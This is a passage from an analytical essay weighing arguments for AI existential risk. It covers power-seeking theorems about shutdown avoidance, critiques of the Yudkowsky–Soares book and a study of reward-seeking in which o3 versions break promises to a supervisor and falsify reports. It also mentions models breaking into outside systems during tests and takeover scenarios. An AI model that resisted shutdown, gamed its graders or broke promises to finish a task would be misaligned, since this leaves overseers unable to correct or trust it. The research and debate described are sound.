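Carlsmith's argument and most of the replies to it depend on whether capable AI systems would seek power at all. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the usual reason for thinking they would in 2008, when he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their designers had built them to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012, and people now call it the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will converge on a few instrumental goals, such as survival and money, because these are useful means to nearly every final goal. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do it while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody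 gave it a wish to survive.

In stating the thesis, Bostrom described instrumental goals that "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" in a wide range of cases, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this easily missed inference because agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may also want only a little. The case for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

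### "Optimal", "power" and "most"

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) replaced part of the verbal claim with a theorem. The paper defines every term exactly, although it proves the theorem in the ordinary way, without Lean.

The agent in these theorems moves between a finite number of states, like a piece on a board. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent collects that reward whenever it visits the state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward in the long run, so an agent following it never makes a mistake.

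The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, if we don't know its goal. For a state s,

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for s, V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and the average is over many reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

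Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. The phrase is not a claim about which goals are common, though it sounds like one. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favor the first as favor the second. The researchers compare this to an election in which every rearrangement has one vote.

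### A fork with three ends

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to end state A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose end state B or C. The agent stays in its end state forever and is very patient, so only that state's reward matters. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. Going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

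The right path also leads to more power. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 after going left. After going right it can expect 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorem itself doesn't require probabilities. If the rewards make left best, for example 9 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, then swapping the rewards of A and B makes right best. This swap pairs each arrangement that favors left with its own arrangement that favors right, so at least as many arrangements favor right as left. In this example, four favor right and two favor left.

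Now let A be shutdown, and suppose that an agent that stays on can choose among n other end states. Shutdown is best only if it has the highest of the n + 1 rewards, so avoiding it is optimal with probability

n/(n + 1).

That is 75% if there are three other end states and 99% if there are 99. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a matching result about shuffled rewards. In a small example with three other states where the agent could settle, at least three quarters of the ways to shuffle the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The earlier paper had proved only that at least half do. The 2022 paper adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

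These results require the agent to care about more than the next state. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer the junction to A and is equally likely to go either way. The fork also has to be irreversible, because an agent that can turn back loses nothing by going left. An action that leads to more power may still be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour.

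### From optimal policies to trained systems

The n/(n + 1) result depends on drawing all the rewards from the same distribution, and AI developers don't choose goals that way. If half of all trained systems valued shutdown above everything else, half would accept it, however many alternatives they had. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

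The theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers much less than the verbal claim. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. It states plainly that it does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Another gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. Developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the resulting behaviour may be far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli concede this, and extend the power-seeking result to other kinds of decision-maker, including some that learn from their surroundings, as long as changing a setting (such as the reward function) can redirect them towards different outcomes. But they still count possible settings, without showing which ones real training tends to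 produce.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of both papers, has since become more critical of the approach. In an online debate with another safety researcher, he had defended studying optimal policies as a useful first simplification. The other researcher objected that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so studying it teaches us little about skilled but imperfect systems. Training might also produce systems that follow rules of conduct instead of pursuing distant goals. Turner later added a note saying he had made "a serious error" by not listening. He still finds the theorems interesting, but now thinks they apply to the goals a system represents internally and uses for planning, not to the reward function that developers train it on.

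An argument from Turner's side of that debate still has some force. People can see that a machine would achieve most goals more easily if it stayed on. A machine more capable than people could presumably see this too, and it wouldn't have to be optimal to act on it. The argument seems right for a machine that makes long-term plans to change the world, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a machine or what its goals would be.

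### Could the machine easily have had other goals?

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks the theorem supports the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why a machine would try to do so. A machine might resist shutdown so that it could go on saving whales. Resistance could still be dangerous, because people can't easily correct a machine that resists shutdown, and any mistake in its goals could become permanent. But this is a danger only if the mistake is serious, so the argument still needs a separate reason to expect serious mistakes.

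Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about which values it is likely to have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favor a crime, without making him more likely to commit one. He expects that training a superintelligent system, even imperfectly, would similarly rule out most of the dangerous arrangements.

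To support this, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a difficult task, because the Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 could probably also have explained why doing so is wrong.

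In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests a better answer to Thorstad. If most possible goals favor seeking power, developers can't be very confident that a new system won't seek it until they have good evidence that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This argument is a good reason to test systems carefully before release, but it doesn't give a probability that a particular system will seek power, because training doesn't pick goals at random.

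One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the agent could settle in any of 97 states in Dreamland or three outside it, and the rewards are random, there is a 97% chance that the best state is in Dreamland. If this reasoning is sound, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as more or less the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and it can't show that they would avoid shutdown either.

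### When power-seeking follows by default

Tarsney's argument that an agent would tend to avoid shutdown doesn't rely on counting states. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, so it chooses the plan with the best average result by its own standards. Tarsney assumes that its utilities are drawn at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and practically never makes every outcome equally good. Each plan gives each outcome a probability, and on this view an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of these probabilities.

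Suppose one option allows everything that a second option allows, and more. Whatever its goals, an agent can do at least as well with the larger option, and for some goals it can do better, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger option extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, such an agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival is usually the larger option, because a machine that stays on can do nothing and get much the same result as if it were off. This also deals with Dreamland, since a machine that stays on can count sheep too. The match is imperfect, though, because people might treat a machine that refused to switch off very differently from one that obeyed, even if it then did nothing.

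Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks some definitions of power make such results too easy. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his own definition doesn't refer to the agent's particular ends. He adds that his result has the nontrivial consequence that an agent will sometimes accept a risk to gain more power.

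Gallow also studied agents with random desires and found that rationality alone makes only some kinds of choice more likely, one of which is leaving less to chance. For example, suppose two options each guarantee one outcome, a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes, and the four outcomes' utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best option only 29% of the time, while each guaranteed outcome is best about 35% of the time, because averaging two utilities makes a very high value less likely.

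According to Thorstad, Gallow also found that agents tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. But a machine that could do everything its human partners do would lose few options without them.

Tarsney himself proves that there are limits to what we can predict from power. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8% each. To compare how much power the two options give, the table shows the chance of a good outcome under each for two kinds of agent.

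| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent choosing between ruling out a bad outcome and making a good one more likely should do the first if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict such choices unless we know something about the agent's goals. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so power will often be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

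The claim that agents tend to seek power is a better guide to what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Suppose an agent values total control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try to take control if its chance of success is greater than the value it expects otherwise. An agent that expects only 0.25 will try with a 30% chance of success, but one that expects 0.99 will try only if it is more than 99% sure to succeed. The case for expecting power-seeking is therefore much stronger if one machine could overpower everyone else than if many rivals could stop it. Carlsmith estimates separately whether systems will seek power and whether they can take it from humanity, but an easier takeover makes both more likely.

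### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Turner and Tarsney both had to choose mathematical definitions for ordinary words, and a proof can't show whether they chose well. Mathematicians who use Lean have the same problem, and they have recorded how often translating a statement into Lean goes wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that by 2 October 2026 the collection contained 3,604 statements and its contributors had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements needed several.

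*Formal Conjectures* itself gives different totals, with 7,559 statements (including thousands of small tests) and 291 fixes sorted by cause. It also reports an audit of 100 statements, 14 of which didn't faithfully match the original mathematics. Of those 14, four were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than intended, and seven had changed slightly but were at least as hard as the originals.

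One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about all such polynomials, because no counterexample could exist.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a similar mistake in a collection of combinatorics problems. A condition was supposed to pick out the smallest period of a pattern by ruling out every smaller one, but the definition allowed zero as a period of any pattern. Nothing could meet the condition, so the theorem was trivial to prove. Their automated checks of five widely used collections and their variants produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software could certify the problem, for instance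 with a counterexample. (These numbers aren't error rates, because many of the variants contain the same problems.)

Lean's kernel checks only the formal version, so somebody has to judge whether it matches the original. *Formal Conjectures* uses AI systems to try to prove and disprove its statements, and inspecting the results mostly turns up misformalisations. It also uses small tests to check new definitions. A test asking for one example of a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake.

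### Two meanings of "power"

In 252 of the 291 classified fixes, the original mathematics was accurate and explicit, and the mistake was in the Lean translation. Someone who knew Lean could correct it by comparing the translation with the original. In the other 39, the original left something out or contained an error. Arguments about AI have this second problem much more often, because they are rarely stated exactly enough to check a formal version against.

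Turner's theorem defines a "goal" as a reward function, and Tarsney's defines it as a ranking of final outcomes. A real AI system may have nothing that closely resembles either. Philosophers also disagree about what a rational agent does with its goals. *Instrumental Divergence* finds a bias towards preserving them, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their goals won't change. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

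We can test definitions of power on simple cases, as the Lean contributors test theirs. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, so their main definition implies that you have the power to win the lottery. That seems wrong, and they offer another version based on the policies an agent knows how to find. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone else's choice of toppings, and his definition implies that each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

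The pizza example shows a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe. It is easier to show that agents with almost any goal would seek power if power means the ability to get what you want, but showing that powerful AI would be a disaster requires power to mean control over people, or at least control that people lose. The friends have the first kind of power without taking anything from one another. An argument that switches from the first meaning to the second has the same flaw that Müller and Cannon claimed to find in arguments about "intelligence".

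The two meanings may often go together. If a machine and its developers want different things and neither will give way, the machine can get what it wants only by stopping them from getting what they want. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly a contest in such cases, but he leaves others to work out exactly when gaining power requires disempowering someone else. Until someone does, the step from the theorems to human disempowerment remains a verbal argument.

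The team that formalised theorems from the *Annals* asked the authors when it couldn't tell what a statement meant. Asking Omohundro and Bostrom would be less helpful, partly because neither used the word "power" much. Also, whether a definition of "goal" fits future AI systems depends on how those systems will work, which nobody knew when they were writing, in 2008 and 2012.

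## “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”: a verbal argument held with near certainty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes its whole case for catastrophe in ordinary language, and with far more confidence than Carlsmith. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think superhuman AI built with anything like current methods will almost certainly kill everyone, so governments should stop companies from building it.

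### The argument in seven steps

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's reasoning, which we can write as seven steps.

| Step | What the book mainly relies on | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody builds superhuman AI | The "if" in the title | Assumed |
| 2. Its developers train it without understanding how it works | How training adjusts billions of numbers | Argued |
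| 3. Training gives it drives that they didn't intend | Evolution, and an experiment by Anthropic | Mostly analogy |
| 4. It pursues those drives persistently | An OpenAI model that started up a server to finish a task | Argued from examples |
| 5. Nearly all such drives would be disastrous for people | The small share of drives that suit us, and what people do to orangutans | Argued, with an analogy |
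| 6. People can't stop it | Its speed, its ability to copy itself, and a chess program | Argued, with an analogy |
| 7. Lessons from weaker systems aren't enough to prevent this | The difference between training and having real power | Partly argued, partly assumed |

Step 2 describes training accurately. A model starts as billions of random numbers, and training repeatedly makes small changes to each of them to produce better outputs. Developers can read every number but can't tell from them how the model will behave. However, not knowing how something works isn't evidence that it will go wrong. For example, people bred useful dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

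Shortening the argument doesn't reduce the number of assumptions it needs. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* examines a version with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise contains most of the assumptions in the table, but they are harder to see there.

### Many routes that share a premise

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their conclusion depends on being right about a long chain of events. They distinguish "hard calls", such as how an AI would defeat humanity, from "easy calls", such as who would win. For example, Stockfish, a chess program, will beat any human player, although nobody can predict its exact moves. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI that can do science and engineering. It argues that such a system would have many possible advantages over people,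 including speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform us quickly.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, extends this to the whole problem and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. He says humanity will survive only if the world gives somebody the time and opportunity to use AI well, researchers solve alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI recognises a real solution and keeps the technology from leaking. Each of these needs several other things to go right, so there are many ways to fail.

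Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads there is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and nobody has to predict which. But suppose that all four need the same premise, for instance that training leaves the AI with goals its developers didn't intend, and that this premise is 60% likely. If each route has a 50% chance when the premise is true and no chance when it is false, the total is

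0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 56%.

Finding more routes barely changes this. Even a hundred of them couldn't raise the total above 60%.

Every route to extinction in the book's argument depends on at least three premises: the AI has unintended goals, pursues them persistently and is able to overpower people. If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of extinction by these routes can't exceed 73%, however many ways the AI could overpower people. Someone who is 95% sure of the conclusion has to be more than 98% sure of each premise, on average.

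Soares acknowledges that his requirements for survival are correlated because they all depend on how competently humanity handles AI. He accepts that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. As an invented example, suppose that humanity has a 70% chance of surviving if it handles AI competently and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If there is a 10% chance that it is competent, the risk of ruin is about 91%. If there is a 30% chance, the risk is about 78%. A longer list of problems might reduce the 2%, but it would make little difference to either total.

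So Soares's figure mostly reflects a judgment about human institutions. His main evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. But governments also paid for vaccines that were ready within a year. One pandemic is weak evidence for being 90% sure how the world would respond to a different danger.

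The commenter titotal pointed out that Soares's model also omits the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is easy to beat. AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after only about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint, though not a proof, that people are similarly weak at science.

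Defeating humanity differs from winning at chess because the two sides don't start with equal resources. Stockfish beats everyone from the normal starting position, but a strong player who starts with an extra queen should beat Stockfish. People start with all the armies, factories and power stations. We are sure about Stockfish because it has played an enormous number of games, but we have no similar record for estimating how big a head start people would need against a superhuman AI, or how fast they would give theirs away.

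### Evolution or dog breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. When their descendants gained enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. If developers reward a system when people express approval, it may end up preferring something that accompanied approval during training. Once it has enough power, it might drug people to make them look happy, or pursue something unrelated to people.

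Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks this analogy is weak. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) responds to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky that made many of the same arguments. Christiano considers animal breeding a better comparison because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the current range of human abilities, and that with careful breeders this might break down only far beyond that range. A commenter who agreed with most of Christiano's points was unsure about this one, and nobody has tested it.

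Evolution shows that selecting creatures for one thing can produce creatures that want another. This refutes the claim that training must produce the intended goals, but it is much weaker support for the claim that training "almost certainly" won't. If we treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, one failure in one attempt makes a second failure 67% likely. Comparing AI training to breeding or raising children instead would give different numbers, and choosing between these comparisons is a judgment about how AI training works.

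### Does a capable AI have to want anything?

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists weaknesses in the basic argument for AI catastrophe. As Grace outlines it, the argument begins with the claim that superhuman systems will probably be "goal-directed", because goal-directed behaviour is useful enough that companies will pay for it and because training may produce it by accident. One of her objections is that the term is vague. A system that finishes a coding project is goal-directed in a sense, and companies certainly want that. But the argument depends on a system that cares about how the world turns out after the project is over, and demand for systems that finish projects doesn't show that anyone will get one that cares about this.

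Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work deals with some of her objections and that a slight change to the argument removes the rest. That is a legitimate way to defend a conclusion, and Axiom did the same when it replaced John Walter's faulty proof. But anyone could check that the theorem had stayed the same, whereas repairing a verbal argument can also slightly change its conclusion, for example from "will kill everyone" to "could be very dangerous".

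Changing Lanes' *Book Review* originally complained that the book never shows why a capable AI must want things. The reviewer later added some evidence against this complaint. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of their grades were positive. When it told them that a positive grade would lead to punishment, only 3% were positive. The models were apparently choosing grades for their effects, which is a simple form of wanting something. But they seemed to want to spare the author punishment, which is hardly an alien drive.

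Even an AI with strange goals might not kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. The book's own example is orangutans, whose forests people cut down without wishing them any harm. Both examples are accurate, and they suggest that a powerful species can treat weaker ones very badly without exterminating them all. This is a good objection to "everyone dies", but orangutans have no say in what happens to them, and it would still be an existential catastrophe if humans permanently lost control in the same way.

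### What happens before the first superhuman AI

According to Lawfare's review, the book's thesis depends on three questions that the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The book's better-informed critics disagree with it most about the third question.

Christiano lists 19 points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky, including that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity and that there may be no clear warning. He also lists 27 disagreements. The first is that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. Christiano accepts only the first claim. A parachutist also has to get the first jump right, but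 can practise on the ground and copy people who have already jumped.

He adds that developers can probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to use the findings from the experiments. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though less so for scientists.

Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, says the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. She first described one as the idea that AI would suddenly improve itself at enormous speed. When a critic objected in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she agreed that her description was too extreme. She still thinks the book's story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it, because otherwise people would already have experience with nearly equal systems and could use some of them for defence.

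Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, liked most of the book, but he writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the period before superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. MIRI holds that present work is relevant but insufficient. The philosopher William MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that, when future researchers may have help from AI and extra time. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replied that the real question is how anyone can be sure the work will be sufficient.

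MacAskill doesn't need to be sure of that, because he puts the risk at 1% to 10% rather than close to zero. Thinking that alignment work might fail is a good reason to worry and to support precautions, but believing that extinction is nearly certain requires evidence that the work will fail.

### How strong a claim is the book making?

Bensinger, who wrote that reply to MacAskill, cares more about whether readers support slowing AI down than about whether they put the risk at 20% or far higher. He argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but as MacAskill answered, it isn't the book's argument. Shlegeris made the same complaint, and he thinks the book fails to justify its central claim that superintelligence built on current trends would very probably kill everyone.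 Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, also found the book overconfident, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although he called it "a much-needed missing piece".

The exchange also shows how easily people misunderstand arguments in ordinary language. Bensinger concluded from MacAskill's short review that MacAskill more or less wanted governments to let AI companies carry on. MacAskill said he believed nothing of the kind. Shlegeris at first thought Bensinger's description was a deliberate caricature, then realised it was an honest mistake. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident but also blamed MacAskill for being evasive. They had all spent years on the subject and were discussing only a few paragraphs, so misunderstandings are probably more likely when newcomers interpret a whole book.

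### Loose concepts and missing critics

Some critics object to this whole way of arguing more than to particular steps. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (later one of Carlsmith's reviewers) said that the published arguments for working on AI risk relied on vague abstractions, such as "optimisation power" and "general intelligence", and on toy examples like the paperclip factory. In those examples, somebody gives a finished superintelligence a badly worded goal, whereas real developers train a system towards a goal while its abilities are still growing. They can also train it to do things that nobody knows how to specify exactly, such as recognising a face.

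*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids the paperclip problem because its argument is about training and doesn't involve anyone writing down a goal. Garfinkel had warned about "justification drift", in which people stay just as worried while their reasons change. A change of reasons may simply be an improvement, but someone who relied on the old argument should have become less sure when it failed and more sure when they found a better one. If their confidence never changed, it probably came from something other than the arguments.

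Garfinkel also said that hardly any sceptical experts had written careful, point-by-point criticism. This is much less true now. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book by Carlsmith, MacAskill and others, and Grace and Christiano had already published criticism of their own. But some criticism stayed private. One commenter told Christiano that they had written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky's earlier essay and shown it to nobody. Yudkowsky was right to ask why, because readers can't weigh objections they haven't seen.

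The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who puts the risk at about 10%, thinks this kind of selection distorts the whole debate. His *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* describes a small, clever community that has spent years producing arguments for AI risk, while no community has put as much work into arguments against it. People who hear the case and think it is nonsense usually move on to something else. He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this with Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time on defending the faith than on attacking it, so the defenders have a ready answer to every common objection. MIRI likewise publishes answers to common questions about each chapter of the book, and although those answers may be good, their number is only weak evidence that MIRI is right.

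Suppose there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, but people have found 15 of the alarming ones and only 3 of the reassuring ones. If each argument changes the odds by a factor of 1.3, a reader who starts at 50% and weighs all 18 correctly ends up about 96% sure of catastrophe. The reader's only mistake is to treat the arguments they have seen as a fair sample.

Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts. His example is the theory that a tax on land is perfectly efficient because nobody can respond to it by producing less land. The reasoning looks airtight, but somebody has to estimate what the land would be worth without its buildings, and may get it wrong. Christiano similarly thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about how AI will behave outside its training are roughly right, but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps later.

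Yudkowsky may have good intuitions that he can't fully put into words. Christiano compares him to a mathematician who feels that a theorem is true. When two mathematicians have conflicting intuitions, they settle the matter with a proof. If Yudkowsky's intuitions come from experience rather than proof, Christiano says, they should help him make better predictions than other people.

### The same objections to optimism

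Optimistic arguments use loose concepts too. "Aligned" may mean that a model is polite in conversation, or that it would never misuse total power, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second. The comparison to breeding is an analogy, just like the comparison to evolution. Sempere suggests that people might adapt to advanced AI as they did to electricity and the internet, but this comparison assumes AI will remain something people use.

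Christiano writes that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, since any one of several methods might work. If four independent methods each have a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 94%. But if all four depend on serious failures showing up early enough to fix, and that is 60% likely, the chance falls to 56%. Accepting both this figure and the 56% chance of catastrophe would be inconsistent, because they add up to more than 100%. Each calculation can seem reasonable on its own, so it helps to do both.

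Selection works differently for optimists. Many sceptics never write anything, so the published case for safety is probably weaker than the best case somebody could make. But AI companies have far more money than MIRI and commercial reasons to spread reassuring arguments. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and it probably depends on whether a reader spends more time on AI safety forums or on company announcements.

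These objections weaken extreme conclusions the most, in either direction. If a chain of reasoning has a one-in-three chance of containing a serious mistake, it can't by itself justify 95% confidence in doom or 99.9% confidence in safety. An estimate such as Sempere's 10% depends much less on any single argument, so finding a mistake in one would not change it much.

### An experiment on what training produces

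Researchers can now partly test the claim that training gives AI unintended drives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which also bears on Carlsmith's third premise. A model that aims for a good score normally behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards good behaviour.

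The researchers separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then did what its documents said the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

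They did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from one training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
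|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the researchers added any false beliefs, the late version broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. So it could keep its word, but mostly did so when it had learned that honesty would earn a better score. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The grader's influence on harmless coding style choices also grew over training, while changes were much smaller in conflicts between users, company leaders and European law.

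The method passed some useful checks. When the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, the method usually identified the right one, though it did worse with a model trained to please users. It also found much more reward-seeking in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during another group's training. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results.

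The result supports the claim that training can produce something other than what developers intended, but it fits the evolution analogy less well. The analogy predicts drives that were only correlated with success in training, as a taste for sugar was correlated with survival. A model that seeks a good score is aiming for success itself, like an ancestor who deliberately tried to have as many descendants as possible. This failure is also much less mysterious than the alien preferences in the book, since researchers had predicted it years before. It could still be dangerous, because a powerful enough system might take control of the scoring.

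The study also gives some support to Christiano's view, because it shows people learning about a serious alignment problem from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. But Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may undermine this kind of learning. A model that acts to get high scores from its graders will tend to do well on safety tests, so good results will no longer distinguish it from a model that developers can trust.

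The study doesn't test whether an AI would pursue its goals for years, or whether it could overpower anyone. It is also only indirect evidence for the shared premise in the earlier calculation, that training leaves a superhuman system with unintended goals, because developers would normally add safety training. Suppose, as a guess, that the result is 20% more likely if that premise is true than if it is false. The probability of the premise then rises from 60% to 64%, and the chance of catastrophe by any of the four routes rises from 56% to 60%. The same result in several companies' finished models, after full safety training and on long projects, would justify a much bigger increase.

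## Arguments put to forecasters and graded by events

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99% sure that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043. A reader who can't settle such disputes by checking each step of the arguments could instead ask people with good forecasting records to listen to both sides, and then see which of their forecasts come true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict very consequential events, has tried this.

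### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and arguments.

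The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had little to gain from persuading others of something false. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best long-range forecasts, so it also asked participants to predict each other's answers to those questions. This encourages careful thought, but it rewards agreement with a group that may be wrong.

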